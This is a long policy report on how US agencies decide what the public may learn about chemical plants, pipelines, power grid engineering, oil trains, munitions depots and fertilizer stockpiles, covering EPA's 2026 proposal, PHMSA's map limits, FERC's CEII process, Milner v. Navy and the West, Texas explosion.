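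Ending translation would affect a smaller group, residents who cannot read an accident history in English, and a better website would not help them. EPA argues that translation could cost facilities a significant amount without a matching benefit, and it cites the president's March 2025 order making English the official language. It has still asked whether it should keep translation for immediate emergencies, or for the main local language other than English.

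EPA also asked for comments on two alternatives. Under the first, it would keep the limited tool but leave it out of the regulations. The public would see the same data, but a later administration could change or withdraw the tool without a new rulemaking. Under the second, EPA would repeal all the 2024 disclosure requirements and close the tool permanently. Residents would again have to get the information through reading rooms, officials or FOIA requests.

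The EPA itself makes a good case against permanent closure. It writes that closure might leave communities and emergency responders without critical information and might put the agency in breach of FOIA again. It also calls the reading rooms an inefficient way to get information that Congress chose not to restrict, since even large states have few of them and they are generally far from the plants.

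### Who wants what

The American Chemistry Council welcomed the proposal on the day EPA announced it. Its statement, *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026), praised a "data-driven, performance-focused approach" and did not mention the tool that the council had asked EPA to remove a year earlier. ACD, which represents chemical distributors and also signed the 2025 letter, supported most of the proposal but warned that even the limited tool would create needless security risks.

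In May 2026, 18 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Zeldin with the same worry. *Red AGs warn Zeldin of chemical facility security risks* (Borst, 2026) reported the letter as a renewed call to take the database down. *Attorney General Marshall Calls on EPA to Protect Chemical Facility Data Tools* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a more conditional position. The group wanted EPA to audit the tool for security before launch, design it with federal security officials, let facilities contest disclosures they think endanger them, and remove or combine any data that could identify a particular facility. EPA could adopt all but the last of these requests and still have a useful tool. A count of the plants in a state that hold a certain gas would be harmless, but it wouldn't tell residents what is stored at the plant near them.

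In comments published by the California Attorney General's Office, states and cities on the other side asked EPA to keep the 2024 requirements, including translation, and to restore the tool immediately with its map.

The most detailed criticism of the disclosure changes came from the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics, technologists and non-profit staff that tracks how the government handles environmental data. In the group's comment, *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) object that EPA bases its security case on a report that is more than 25 years old. They note that EPA concedes in the proposal that it knows of no new data linking the disclosure of this kind of information to more crime or more intentional releases. EPA also cites the Toxics Release Inventory as proof that it can publish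 facts about facilities and chemicals without increasing the security risk. If so, it is unclear what EPA would gain by removing the map.

Chernila and Pacenza also tested the claim that disclosure is a burden. EPA estimates that the 2024 information requirements cost $12.8 million a year, or $1,112 for each of the 11,510 facilities registered in 2023. Actual costs differ between a refinery and a farm supplier, but the average is small for almost any business that handles these chemicals. The $12.8 million is only about 5 percent of what EPA expects the whole proposal to save. The largest saving, about $169 million a year, would come from dropping a requirement that some refineries and chemical plants adopt safer technologies or other protective measures.

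That partly supports their complaint that EPA describes a release as catastrophic when discussing terrorists but manageable when discussing prevention. They also argue that any release serious enough to attract terrorists is serious enough that people need to know about it. This is true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a more dangerous plant gives its neighbours a stronger reason to want the details and officials a stronger reason to worry about who else reads them.

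Critics of the tool's removal also raise a procedural objection that is harder to answer. While the tool was offline, EPA asked the public whether its changes to the tool struck the right balance, so commenters could not compare the old version with the new one. The critics add that the removal made the proposal look like an expansion of access, when it would provide less access than people had in 2024. Both descriptions are accurate, because the proposal would give people more access than they had under the 2019 rule but less than they had in the first months after the 2024 rule.

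### Neither the tool nor a final rule

EPA accepted comments until May 11, 2026. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond had reported in *RMP Rulemaking Redux* that the agency was aiming for a final rule in late 2026. Another firm, Spencer Fane, still expected one that year in its August article, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). EPA does not appear to have issued a final rule by the start of December. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of pending federal rules lists it at the proposal stage, and in late November EPA's access page still described the tool as offline and the final rule as pending.

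The 2024 rule is therefore still law, but for now a resident who wants the accident history of a nearby plant has roughly the same choices as before March 2024. Residents' right to ask a facility directly is among the requirements due to take effect in 2027, according to The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026), and EPA proposes to cancel that right before then.

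### Why better evidence has not settled it

Since 2017, EPA has had the same two assessments from 2000 available. In 2019 it relied on the Justice Department's assessment of the danger of disclosure. In 2024 and 2026 it cited its own assessment, which found that disclosure would probably reduce accidents. It has also added some newer studies of attacks and public preparedness, which mostly support openness, but the 2026 proposal is more restrictive than the 2024 rule even though both cite the same studies.

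The tool's 13 months online could not have settled the question either. Suppose that an attack on one of these plants would normally happen once in 50 years, and that the tool doubled the chance. The expected number of attacks in 13 months would still have been only about 0.04, so a year without one is what everybody should have predicted. The benefit would be nearly as hard to see. EPA counted 81 accidents in 2023, as Chernila and Pacenza note, and chance alone could easily move such a number by nine or so from one year to the next. If the tool had prevented one accident in ten, nobody could have told from a single year's figures. (The attack rate, the doubling and the one in ten are all invented for illustration.)

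When the data can't settle a question, the result depends on which side has to prove its case. The 2026 proposal applies inconsistent standards of proof. EPA wants to remove burdens on companies where there is no "specific data available" to show that they reduce accidents, yet it would remove the map without specific data to show that the map increases attacks. The difference is defensible because accidents are common enough to study, while a government that waits for data on mass-casualty attacks may get it only after an attack. EPA could have made that argument openly and said how large a risk it had in mind, but it referred instead to "balancing", a term that would fit almost any rule.

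The disagreement has limits. No administration since 2000 has put the OCA results online, and even the 2026 proposal would publish chemical names and accident histories for the whole country without requiring users to identify themselves. The rules that keep changing are those in between, on the map, the wider search and the right to question an owner. An AI model can imitate these by plotting facilities, sorting them or compiling a profile of one. If a developer had told a model to provide whatever EPA provides, its answers would have had to change in March 2024 and again in April 2025, even though the plants had not become safer or more dangerous.

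## Who may see detailed maps of pipelines and the power grid?

EPA has repeatedly changed its position on whether residents may see chemical plants on a map. The federal pipeline regulator has shown the public its map since 2007, but limits how far anyone can zoom in. The energy regulator withholds engineering details of power lines and gas facilities from the public, but gives them to outsiders who identify themselves, explain why they need them and sign an agreement.

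### A map with a zoom limit

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, runs the National Pipeline Mapping System. The system covers transmission pipelines, which carry natural gas or hazardous liquids such as crude oil over long distances. It also covers liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants and breakout tanks, which temporarily hold liquid from a pipeline, but not the small lines that bring gas to houses. Every year companies must send PHMSA the routes of their transmission pipelines or confirm that nothing has changed.

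Before September 11, 2001, anyone could view the National Pipeline Mapping System online. The government took it down after the attacks. In 2004 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the pipeline regulators worked out what to share, according to *National Pipeline Mapping System Data Security* (Fox and Nelson, about 2014), a presentation by staff of TSA and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. A public viewer opened in 2007.

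The public can view pipelines in one county or offshore area at a time on the map viewer run by the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). Users can zoom in to a scale of 1:24,000, at which an inch stands for 2,000 feet, and the lines disappear if they zoom in further, according to *Standards for Pipeline, Liquefied Natural Gas and Breakout Tank Farm Operator Submissions* (2027), a manual for pipeline companies that PHMSA released early. PHMSA's *USDOT National Pipeline Mapping System* (2023) attributes this to the agency's security policy and adds that users cannot download the data. They can print a map and see who operates a line and what it carries. The viewer omits details that PHMSA considers sensitive, such as the pipe's diameter, according to the agency's *National Pipeline Mapping System Data Resources for Government* (2024).

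In May 2025 PHMSA added a national view, the same year that the Department of Homeland Security closed its public portal of infrastructure maps. It shows pipelines only when zoomed out past 1:20,000,000, where an inch covers more than 300 miles and the 48 contiguous states are about nine inches wide. LNG plants and tanks stay visible as the user zooms in, until an inch covers just under 5 miles. People can therefore see a rough sketch of the whole network, or see one county in enough detail to learn that a pipeline runs somewhere near a school.

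Officials and pipeline companies have a fuller version. PHMSA gives accounts only to employees of government agencies, including emergency responders, and of companies that must submit data, according to its page *Apply for Access to NPMS Applications*. What they see depends on their job. In the examples in PHMSA's *What data may I access?*, a state emergency manager may see all of Wyoming, a city firefighter the county around the city, and a TSA employee the entire country. A company sees only its own pipelines. Consultants need a sponsor who already has an account. By 2018, more than 4,000 emergency responders had access to the data or the mapping applications, according to a PHMSA fact sheet.

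The limit on positional accuracy is less settled than the zoom limit. PHMSA's *National Pipeline Mapping System* (2018), a catalogue entry that the agency last changed in September 2026, gives the accuracy as plus or minus 500 feet. The 2018 fact sheet gives the same figure for the system's data in general, so the limit seems to have begun as a gap in what the government knew rather than a blur added for security. From 2027, companies must submit the locations of hazardous liquid lines, and gas lines near people, to within 50 feet, and everything else to within 100 feet. PHMSA will then hold data five to ten times as precise as the published figure, and will have to decide whether to blur the public's copy. Even without a blur, the zoom limit would still hide some detail, because at 1:24,000, 50 feet is a fortieth of an inch, about the thickness of the line on the screen.

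### Why the public gets a map at all

Someone who digs without knowing about a pipeline can break it. The public map can warn people that a line is nearby, but PHMSA tells them never to use it as a guide for digging. They should instead call 811, the national number for local one-call centres, which alert companies with lines in the area so that the companies can mark them on the ground. Members of the public can therefore learn a line's exact location, but at the site where someone is about to dig.

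Home buyers and planners need less precision. A family looking at a house can find out whether a transmission line runs nearby and whom to ask about it. PHMSA's *PIPA Recommended Practice BL01* advises local governments to show transmission pipelines on the maps they use for development planning, which lets them notice a conflict before someone builds a nursing home beside a pipeline. Hiding a pipeline's general route would also achieve little, since companies have to put up markers where their pipelines cross public roads.

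Landowners still have reason to complain about the map. It can be off by 500 feet either way, so the pipe could be anywhere in a band 1,000 feet wide, while a square one-acre lot is only about 209 feet across. The owner may be unable to tell whether the line crosses the lot, the neighbour's or neither. The 811 service works well for people who plan to dig. A title search should show a buyer whether a pipeline company has the right to cross the land, but it would not show a line just over the boundary. To find out about that line, the buyer has to ask the company, whose public contact PHMSA lists.

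### Location is public, engineering is not

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission of electricity and gas and licenses hydroelectric dams, so its files contain technical drawings and studies of power lines, pipelines and dams. After the 2001 attacks, it removed documents likely to contain detailed specifications from public access and told people to request them under FOIA (FERC 2020). This worked poorly for people with a real need for the documents, because most were probably exempt from FOIA and FERC could not make exceptions for particular requesters. FERC (2003) called the law "an unsatisfactory tool" for this purpose and created a coordinator to handle requests outside it.

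The coordinator deals with critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), which FERC now calls critical energy/electric infrastructure information. FERC defines it as specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed infrastructure that meets four conditions:

- it gives details about producing, generating, transmitting or distributing energy;
- it could be useful to a person planning an attack;
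- it is exempt from mandatory release under FOIA;
- it gives strategic information beyond the location of the infrastructure.

The last condition matters most to the public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), a document that gives only a facility's general location does not qualify as CEII. FERC has no reason to withhold the route of a power line or the location of a substation that people can see from the road. A study of how the network would respond if that substation failed could well be CEII.

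This boundary is easier to defend than the one around offsite consequence analyses. Residents and attackers both wanted to know from those analyses how far a release could travel. With the grid, a neighbour mostly wants to know where the line will run, and the people who need the engineering details are usually consultants, companies, officials or parties to a dispute. FERC can therefore withhold those details from the general public with fairly little loss to them. The loss is greater when residents oppose a project on technical grounds, because then they need the details too.

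### Asking FERC for the details

Suppose residents hire an engineer to check whether a proposed power line is necessary, and the engineer needs a network study that FERC treats as CEII.

The engineer first has to establish who is asking for the maps. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) required a signed request with the person's name, any former names, title, address and telephone number. If the request was made on someone else's behalf, it also had to include the same contact details for them. The coordinator could ask for the requester's date and place of birth.

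The request must also explain the particular need for the information and its intended use. According to FERC's 2018 order *FAST Act Section 61003*, the current procedure requires this statement to demonstrate a valid and legitimate need. Curiosity would presumably not qualify, although it is an acceptable reason for a request under FOIA.

The engineer must then sign FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information General Non-Disclosure Agreement*. Under it, the engineer may use the study only for the stated purpose and discuss it only with people whom FERC has approved for the identical material. The engineer must report any leak within two business days and, if FERC asks for the study back, return or destroy it within 15 days. FERC may audit compliance, and a violation may bring a criminal fine of up to $25,000 a day. The engineer may still base advice on the study and tell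 the residents that the line is unnecessary, but may not show them the pages behind that conclusion unless FERC approves them as well.

The coordinator decides whether the material is CEII and whether to release it. Under an earlier version of the rules, which FERC filed with the White House budget office, the coordinator had to balance the requester's need against the information's sensitivity. Once FERC verifies that a requester is legitimate and poses no security risk, the approval lasts for the rest of the calendar year, and later requests need no new agreement.

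If the coordinator refuses, the engineer can appeal to FERC's General Counsel. Utilities asked for the same right to appeal when the coordinator decided to release their information, but FERC (2008) rejected their request. A court can also rule that material does not qualify as CEII.

These steps don't prove that a requester is honest, but they give FERC a name, a stated purpose and a signed agreement, and lying in that agreement is a crime. This addresses the Justice Department's fear in 2000 that attackers could study targets anonymously. The steps offer less protection against an insider whose job gives them a plausible reason to ask.

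### What Congress added in 2015

Until 2015, FERC relied on its own rules and the general FOIA exemptions to run this system. That December, Congress put the system into the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, a transport law with a section on grid security. The Act exempted CEII directly from FOIA and from state and local disclosure laws. The state and local exemption matters because FERC shares CEII with state agencies, which might otherwise have to release it to anyone who asked.

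Congress also told FERC to write rules for protecting and sharing the information, which FERC (2016) did in Order No. 833. The order set criteria for designating CEII, prohibited unauthorised disclosure and established sanctions for FERC employees and certain others who knowingly and willfully leak it. According to FERC's summary, the order also made it easier to share CEII voluntarily with other governments, grid organisations and the owners and users of the equipment. The Department of Energy can also designate information as CEII.

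A stronger label gives companies more reason to misuse it, for instance to hide an awkward study from a project's opponents. Companies must justify the label and, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), say how long it should apply. They must also separate the public parts of a document from the rest. FERC, the commission that runs the secrecy system, evidently believes that some companies overuse the label. Its *CEII Filing Guide* reports a "continuing concern for CEII filing abuses", and the commission threatens to reject applications that mislabel information.

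### Seven weeks of secrecy about oil trains

In 2014 the Department of Transportation faced a similar choice about trains carrying crude oil. Railroads were moving large amounts of it from the Bakken formation, centred on North Dakota, and several trains had derailed and burned. The worst accident killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013.

On May 7, 2014, the department issued its *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order*, which required railroads running trains with at least a million gallons of Bakken crude, or about 35 tank cars, to notify the emergency response commission of each state the trains crossed. These commissions also receive chemical inventories under the 1986 Act. *Confidentiality rub* (Herr, 2014) reported that the notices gave the expected routes and how much oil would pass through each county in a week. Railroads had to update them if the volume changed by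 more than 25 percent.

The department asked states to sign confidentiality agreements, saying the data were for people with a "need-to-know", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Railroads also wanted secrecy, and some states signed. On June 24, however, McClatchy (2014) reported that the largest haulers of crude appeared to have dropped their demand, and that states, including some that had signed agreements, were publishing the notices without protest from the railroads.

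The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, later wrote that it had "no basis to conclude" that publishing the information harmed transportation safety. State disclosure laws could apply once the agency declined to require secrecy, and it did not have to prove that publication was harmless.

The dispute resumed in 2015, when a new federal rule on tank cars left out the notices to states. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, appealed, arguing that the rule relied on a system designed mainly to stop terrorists and poorly suited to preparing towns for accidents. That May, PHMSA (2015) announced that the 2014 order would stay in force and that the Department of Transportation supported publication wherever state, local and tribal law allowed it.

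Confidentiality agreements have lasted at FERC because Congress backed them with a federal exemption from disclosure and with penalties. The oil-train agreements had much weaker backing. The oil-train notices also gave only weekly estimates for each county, which a fire chief could use to decide how much firefighting foam to keep, but not to predict when the next train would arrive. Anyone beside the track can also see the tank cars go by.

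### What each design restricts

| Design | Facts withheld | Precision | Quantity | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pipeline viewer | Diameter and other sensitive details | Scale limit; about 500 feet | One county at a time, or a national sketch; no downloads | Open to anyone |
| Officials' pipeline map | Depends on the user's role | Finer than the public map | The user's jurisdiction or company | Government and pipeline company employees, and sponsored contractors |
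| CEII | None, once FERC approves the request | Full | The material requested | People with a verified identity, a stated need and a signed agreement |
| Oil-train notices, in states that published them | None | Routes and weekly estimates by county | Everything in the state's notices | Open to anyone |

PHMSA's county rule does not limit how many counties a person may view, whereas a reading-room visitor may see at most ten distant plants a month. PHMSA keeps the details from the public mainly by limiting precision and content, and those limits apply to every county.

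FERC, by contrast, gives an approved person the full document and relies on that person to protect it. This system can fail if even one recipient is careless. Fox and Nelson acknowledged that qualified users of the pipeline data had, on rare occasions, accidentally released maps or data, and that PHMSA had to get the material removed. A blurred map cannot leak details this way because it does not contain them. But everyone gets the blurred map, including people who would have made good use of a more detailed one.

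### Complaints from journalists and security officials

Journalists lose most from rules based on a person's role. According to Fox and Nelson, PHMSA refused requests for pipeline data from "unqualified users", including the media, under a FOIA exemption for law enforcement records that could endanger someone's safety. In *National Pipeline Mapping System, Though Hobbled, Can Help Journalists* (2013), the Society of Environmental Journalists objected to the county limit and argued that the restrictions protected companies and PHMSA from scrutiny. It also called faulty pipelines a consistently more lethal threat to Americans than terrorists, citing explosions that killed 12 people in 2000 and eight in 2010. That comparison may hold for a typical year, but it is wrong for total deaths because the September 11 attacks alone killed nearly 3,000 people.

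PHMSA has since addressed part of this criticism. In 2016 it opened a nationwide layer of pipeline accidents on the public viewer, and the 2025 national view removed the oddest restriction. Reporters can now look for nationwide patterns in past failures, but they still cannot compare the diameter or operating pressure of pipes that failed with those of pipes that did not. The society also doubted that the map was complete or accurate. A Senate bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine one part of that, how PHMSA updates its data on the places where a release would do the most harm, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *PIPELINE Safety Act Section by Section* (2026).

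FERC does give journalists access to CEII, under a separate agreement. They may read it and take notes but cannot disclose it, and FERC "strongly" encourages them to consult its lawyers before publishing a story that uses it. A reporter could learn that a facility is badly protected and be unable to print the evidence. That is hard to avoid if the evidence would help an attacker, but it also gives the agency under scrutiny a say in which evidence can be published.

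Security officials and the industry worry about publishing too much detail. When PHMSA planned to collect more data in 2014, TSA helped it sort the items by whether they could be made public. Pressure and daily throughput were candidates for legal protection as sensitive security information, while the exact type of product in the pipe could potentially go on the public map. The American Gas Association's *Protecting Sensitive Operations Information* (2026) argues that publishing more detail would defeat the existing limits. It cites a failed pipeline bombing and a climate activist who used federally available maps to plan to shut off the flow of oil.

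The activist's case suggests that even approximate maps can help someone choose a place to act. PHMSA accepted some of that risk when it reopened the map, and removing the map now would also remove a warning for everyone who lives or digs near a pipeline. The association's argument is stronger for the engineering details, which few residents need. The association also warns that a government collection of such details is a target for hackers. Fox and Nelson reported that, as of about 2014, no one had tried to hack the mapping system's servers, and since December 2023 PHMSA has required more than a password to log in.

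## What may the public learn about stockpiles of munitions, chemical weapons and fertilizer?

FERC can keep engineering details from the public because Congress gave it an exemption from FOIA. The Navy had no such exemption in 2003, when a resident near Puget Sound, Washington, asked for maps showing how far an explosion at a nearby munitions depot could reach. He took the case to the Supreme Court and won, but he never got the maps. The Army chose to publish what was in its chemical weapons depots. In West, Texas, a fertilizer dealer had reported its stock to the state, but the firefighters who died in the 2013 explosion there did not know that the fertilizer could explode.

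### Blast maps as "personnel" records

The Navy uses Explosive Safety Quantity Distance information to decide how far apart to keep explosives, so that one detonation does not set off another. It often puts the results on maps that show the effects of a hypothetical blast. The resident, Glen Milner, asked for all of this information about the depot in 2003 and 2004. The Navy refused, saying disclosure would threaten the base and the community around it.

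The Navy relied on FOIA's Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". A 1981 federal appeals court ruling gave the Navy a precedent by extending the exemption beyond personnel matters to any mainly internal record whose release would significantly risk helping people get around the law. Lawyers called this reading "High 2", and used "Low 2" for ordinary staff matters such as parking and sick leave. The appeals court in Milner's case accepted High 2 because the blast maps could show a terrorist the most damaging target.

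In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that reading. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, started from the word "personnel". She reasoned that a personnel file is about employees and a personnel department deals with hiring and pay, so personnel rules must be about employment. The maps concern how explosives behave. Kagan added that when Congress wanted to protect records that might help people evade the law, in 1986, it amended the exemption for law enforcement records. It would have had no reason to do so if Exemption 2 already covered those records.

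As a fallback, the government argued that "personnel rules" means rules for personnel to follow. Kagan answered that nearly everything an agency writes helps its staff do their jobs, so this reading would let agencies withhold almost anything. Agencies had already applied the exemption broadly, and the Forest Service had used it to withhold information about where birds nest.

The decision therefore didn't depend on whether the maps were dangerous. Kagan accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in protecting them and listed other ways to do so. The Navy could classify the maps, even after receiving a request for them, or ask Congress for a new exemption. It could also argue that Exemption 7(F) covered the maps as law enforcement records whose release might endanger somebody's life.

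Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wrote separately to develop that last option. The hard part of Exemption 7(F) is showing that an agency compiled a record "for law enforcement purposes". Alito argued that these purposes include preventing crime and keeping a site secure, and that a record can qualify even if someone first made it for another reason. An architect's plan of a federal building might become a law enforcement record once officials give it to the police for security. Under this reading, almost any technical document about a hazardous site could qualify if an official added it to a security file.

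Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, would have kept the 1981 rule because agencies and courts had relied on it for 30 years. His most practical objection concerned classification. The government had warned that classifying information about its buildings would make it harder to share with local fire and police departments. If so, secrecy meant to protect a town could keep its firefighters from learning what hazards they faced.

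### Winning the case and losing the maps

When the case went back to the lower courts, the Navy argued that Exemption 7(F) covered the maps and, as Inside Defense reported, relied heavily on Alito's opinion. No court had to rule on that argument. On December 31, 2011, less than ten months after the Supreme Court's ruling, President Obama signed a defence bill containing a new exemption for the Department of Defense. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite High Court, Navy Keeps WA Town in Dark on Explosion Threat* (2012) complained that the department had asked Congress to slip it into the bill.

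The new law, section 130e of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information*), covers unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in important military infrastructure and that someone could use to cause serious damage. Congress named "explosives safety information (including storage and handling)" as an example, which settled whether blast maps could qualify.

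Before withholding such information, the department must find in writing that the public interest in disclosure "does not outweigh" the interest in preventing it. If the two interests are equal, the record stays secret. The department must explain each decision and give the explanation to anyone who asks. This weighing, which many FOIA exemptions don't require, at least gives residents a chance to argue for disclosure.

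The first decision under the law was about Milner's maps. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*, a senior Pentagon official, Michael Rhodes, wrote in June 2012 that the neighbours had a legitimate interest because an explosion would affect them. But he found the likely harm from disclosure "much more significant" and withheld the maps. The trial court had already indicated it would probably accept the new exemption, so Milner settled. The Navy paid more than $75,000 in legal fees and released about 20 more pages and passages it had earlier blacked out. One of the documents described its plan for dealing with a burning ship.

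Milner said these papers, read alongside maps that were already public, gave him a better idea of the danger, and he planned to take his findings to local officials. His lawyer thought they had got the information they wanted in a different format. To warn the neighbours, Milner had combined scattered public records, which is what the government worries attackers will do.

A second lawsuit tested how much the new law required. Milner had asked for records of a safety review of a planned explosives wharf. In *Milner v. United States Department of Defense et al* (2015), Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled that the department must weigh the public interest separately for each request, but need not ask the public or the requester what that interest is. Under the department's own guidelines, officials were supposed to invite a statement from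 the requester, but Lasnik held that Milner could not enforce the guidelines because they were internal policy without the force of law.

Both sides in that case relied on the fact that some information was already public, and Lasnik rejected both arguments. Milner said that the government had released similar blast distances before without harm. Lasnik let the department withhold the information anyway, because Congress had listed explosives safety information by name. The department said it did not have to search documents that Milner could already read in the records of another lawsuit. Lasnik disagreed, because FOIA has no general exception for documents that are available elsewhere.

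The neighbours needed to know whether a blast could reach their homes, how they would hear of an emergency and where they should go, but not which building on the base held the most explosives. Milner's request for everything covered both kinds of information, and the department withheld the maps entirely. An official could have told people whether any of the blast distances crossed the fence, and roughly where, without releasing the maps. EPA's address checker does something similar for chemical plants. Even this limited answer about the base might reveal something about what it stores, but much less than the maps would.

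### Why the Army published its stockpile

The Army kept most of the country's chemical weapons at eight depots in the continental United States. In November 1985 Congress told the Defense Department to destroy them with maximum protection for the public, and in 1988 the Army chose to burn them where they were. More than 100,000 people lived or worked within about 6 miles of the eight sites, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapon Stockpile* (1994), an audit for Congress. People that close would have had less than an hour to react to a release.

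The Army originally planned to prepare each community by the time it began destroying the weapons there. In 1988, a study found that keeping the weapons posed a greater threat of a major accidental release than destroying them, although both risks were very small. So the towns needed sirens and evacuation plans at once, and the Army set up a program with the Federal Emergency Management Agency to provide them.

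Emergency planners need to know something about a substance to plan for its release. Some nerve agents evaporate and drift downwind quickly, while mustard agent can linger on the ground, which affects whom to warn first and when people can go home. Local planners also needed to know how far a cloud might travel and how soon it would arrive, so they could decide who should leave and who should stay indoors because there was no time to leave. The Army therefore had to share its hazard analysis with 38 counties in ten states. Information shared that widely is hard to keep from the public, and residents need to know about an emergency plan for it to help them much.

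Yet the Army kept the exact size of the stockpile secret until January 22, 1996, when it announced that it held a little over 30,000 tons of chemical agents and gave the types and tonnage at each depot. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Reveals Its Arsenal of Chemicals* noted that the total was about what observers had assumed. Major General Robert Orton, who ran the destruction project, said the figures would speed up the environmental clearances for the incinerators and might show that the Army was "not holding back from regulators and the public". The Senate had not yet approved the treaty banning chemical weapons. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *U.S. Reveals Size of Chemical Weapons Stockpile*, senators distrusted Moscow's figure for its own stockpile and doubted that the United States could verify the destruction of other countries' weapons, which held up approval.

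By 1993 the program had spent about $200 million, but only one of the eight sites had its sirens. GAO blamed confused management, unrealistic schedules and a risk analysis that the Army had not finished. The audit doesn't support the conclusion that secrecy had left the towns unprepared. The unfinished analysis delayed planning guidance, so communities lacked information they needed, but mostly because nobody had produced it. Publishing the tonnage helped the Army with trust and permits, but residents could not use the figures to work out which way to evacuate.

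The disclosure probably did little to weaken security. People already knew roughly what the Army had, and soldiers and guards protected the weapons in bunkers behind fences, so a list of depots helped an attacker less than a list of unguarded warehouses would. This judgement doesn't apply to sites with weaker protection.

The Army had expected to finish destroying its chemical weapons by 2004, but it destroyed the last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on July 7, 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*. Destroying the stockpile protected both the public and the Army's secrets better than any disclosure rule could have, because the neighbours no longer have a stockpile to ask about and the tonnages published in 1996 no longer describe a target.

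### What people in West knew

On the evening of April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes after the first report of fire, ammonium nitrate in the building exploded. This common fertilizer is stable in normal storage but can detonate in a fire. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of whom had come to deal with the emergency, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and schools.

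The company disclosed in its Tier II report for 2012 that it held a maximum of 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, estimated that 40 to 60 tons were there that night and that about 30 exploded.

The company had also filed a risk management plan with EPA, which dealt with its tanks of ammonia, a toxic gas. The plan did not have to cover ammonium nitrate, which destroyed the neighbourhood, because it is not on EPA's list of substances for these plans. The offsite consequence analysis, the most closely guarded record about the plant, left it out too. A resident who read that analysis in a federal reading room would have learned about a possible gas leak but not about the risk of an explosion.

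The CSB found a similar gap in what the firefighters knew. They knew about the danger from the ammonia tanks, but nobody had told them the fertilizer could explode. In its final report, in January 2016, the CSB also criticised their training in hazardous materials, the lack of a plan for a fire at the site, and the thin, contradictory official guidance on ammonium nitrate. The company had stored the fertilizer in wooden bins in a wooden building without sprinklers, and the town had grown towards the site over the years.

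The chemical's name and quantity were already on file, so more disclosure of the usual kind would not have fixed much of this. People lacked an explanation of the chemical's danger and someone responsible for acting on it. A fire chief who understood the hazard could have ordered everyone back from the building, and a town council that understood it might have thought harder about where to allow a nursing home.

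### Was it arson?

Investigators disagree about how the fire started, and the cause affects which lesson people draw. The CSB considered faulty wiring, an electric golf cart kept in the building, and a deliberate act, but could not determine the cause. In May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that someone had set the fire on purpose. It said it had ruled out every reasonable accidental cause after extensive testing, and it offered a reward for information. Critics doubted the method because ruling out the accidental causes investigators can think of does not produce evidence of a crime.

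Industry groups cited the ATF's finding to EPA, arguing that if West was a crime, it was a poor reason for the accident rules EPA issued in 2017. The CSB's chair replied at the time that the explosion was preventable however the fire began. This is the better argument, because a fire of any origin would have reached the same wooden bins. Arson by itself doesn't support secrecy either, because nobody has shown that an arsonist used public records or even knew that the fertilizer could explode. People in a farm town could also have known without public records that the dealer sold fertilizer.

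### Drive around and ask

For years, the Texas health department gave people Tier II reports on request. In May 2014, Attorney General Greg Abbott's office ruled that the department could withhold them under a state homeland security law that keeps the location of chemicals likely to be used in weapons confidential. Ammonium nitrate fits that description, since bombers used it to attack a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people.

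Abbott said that Texans could still find out what was near them by driving around to see where the plants were and asking the companies. State law gave companies ten working days to answer a written request. This approach has some merit as security policy, although it sounded silly to many people. A person who has to ask each company separately cannot easily compile a statewide list, and the company learns who is asking. EPA's 2017 and 2024 rules also relied on people asking the owner.

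But this arrangement has obvious flaws as a way to inform residents. A family has to suspect a building before asking about it, and a fertilizer shed doesn't look dangerous. The company decides what to say, and the ruling removed the easiest way to check its answer, which was to compare it with what the company had told the state. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with residents' federal right, under the 1986 Act, to see a named facility's report.

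Texas could have refused to release the whole database and still answered questions about single sites. Abbott's ruling treated a question about one nearby site much like a request for every site in the state. The Texas legislature did more for safety in 2015, when it required dealers to keep ammonium nitrate away from combustible material and allowed fire marshals to inspect the dealers.

### The security program that had never heard of West

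The Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, should have covered the West plant. Any site that held more than a set amount of one of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the department. The department then decided which sites were at high risk and required them to adopt security plans, which it inspected. West Fertilizer held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but it never filed, and the department did not know the plant existed. Texas had the plant's inventory throughout, so an official who compared the state and federal records could have spotted the gap. In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to share such data better.

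The program had its own category of protected information, called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI). It covers a site's reports to the department about its weaknesses, the site's security plan, the department's inspection records and the risk level the department assigned. Only people with a need to know may see CVI, normally after training. They can include state officials and first responders. The public can't get it through FOIA.

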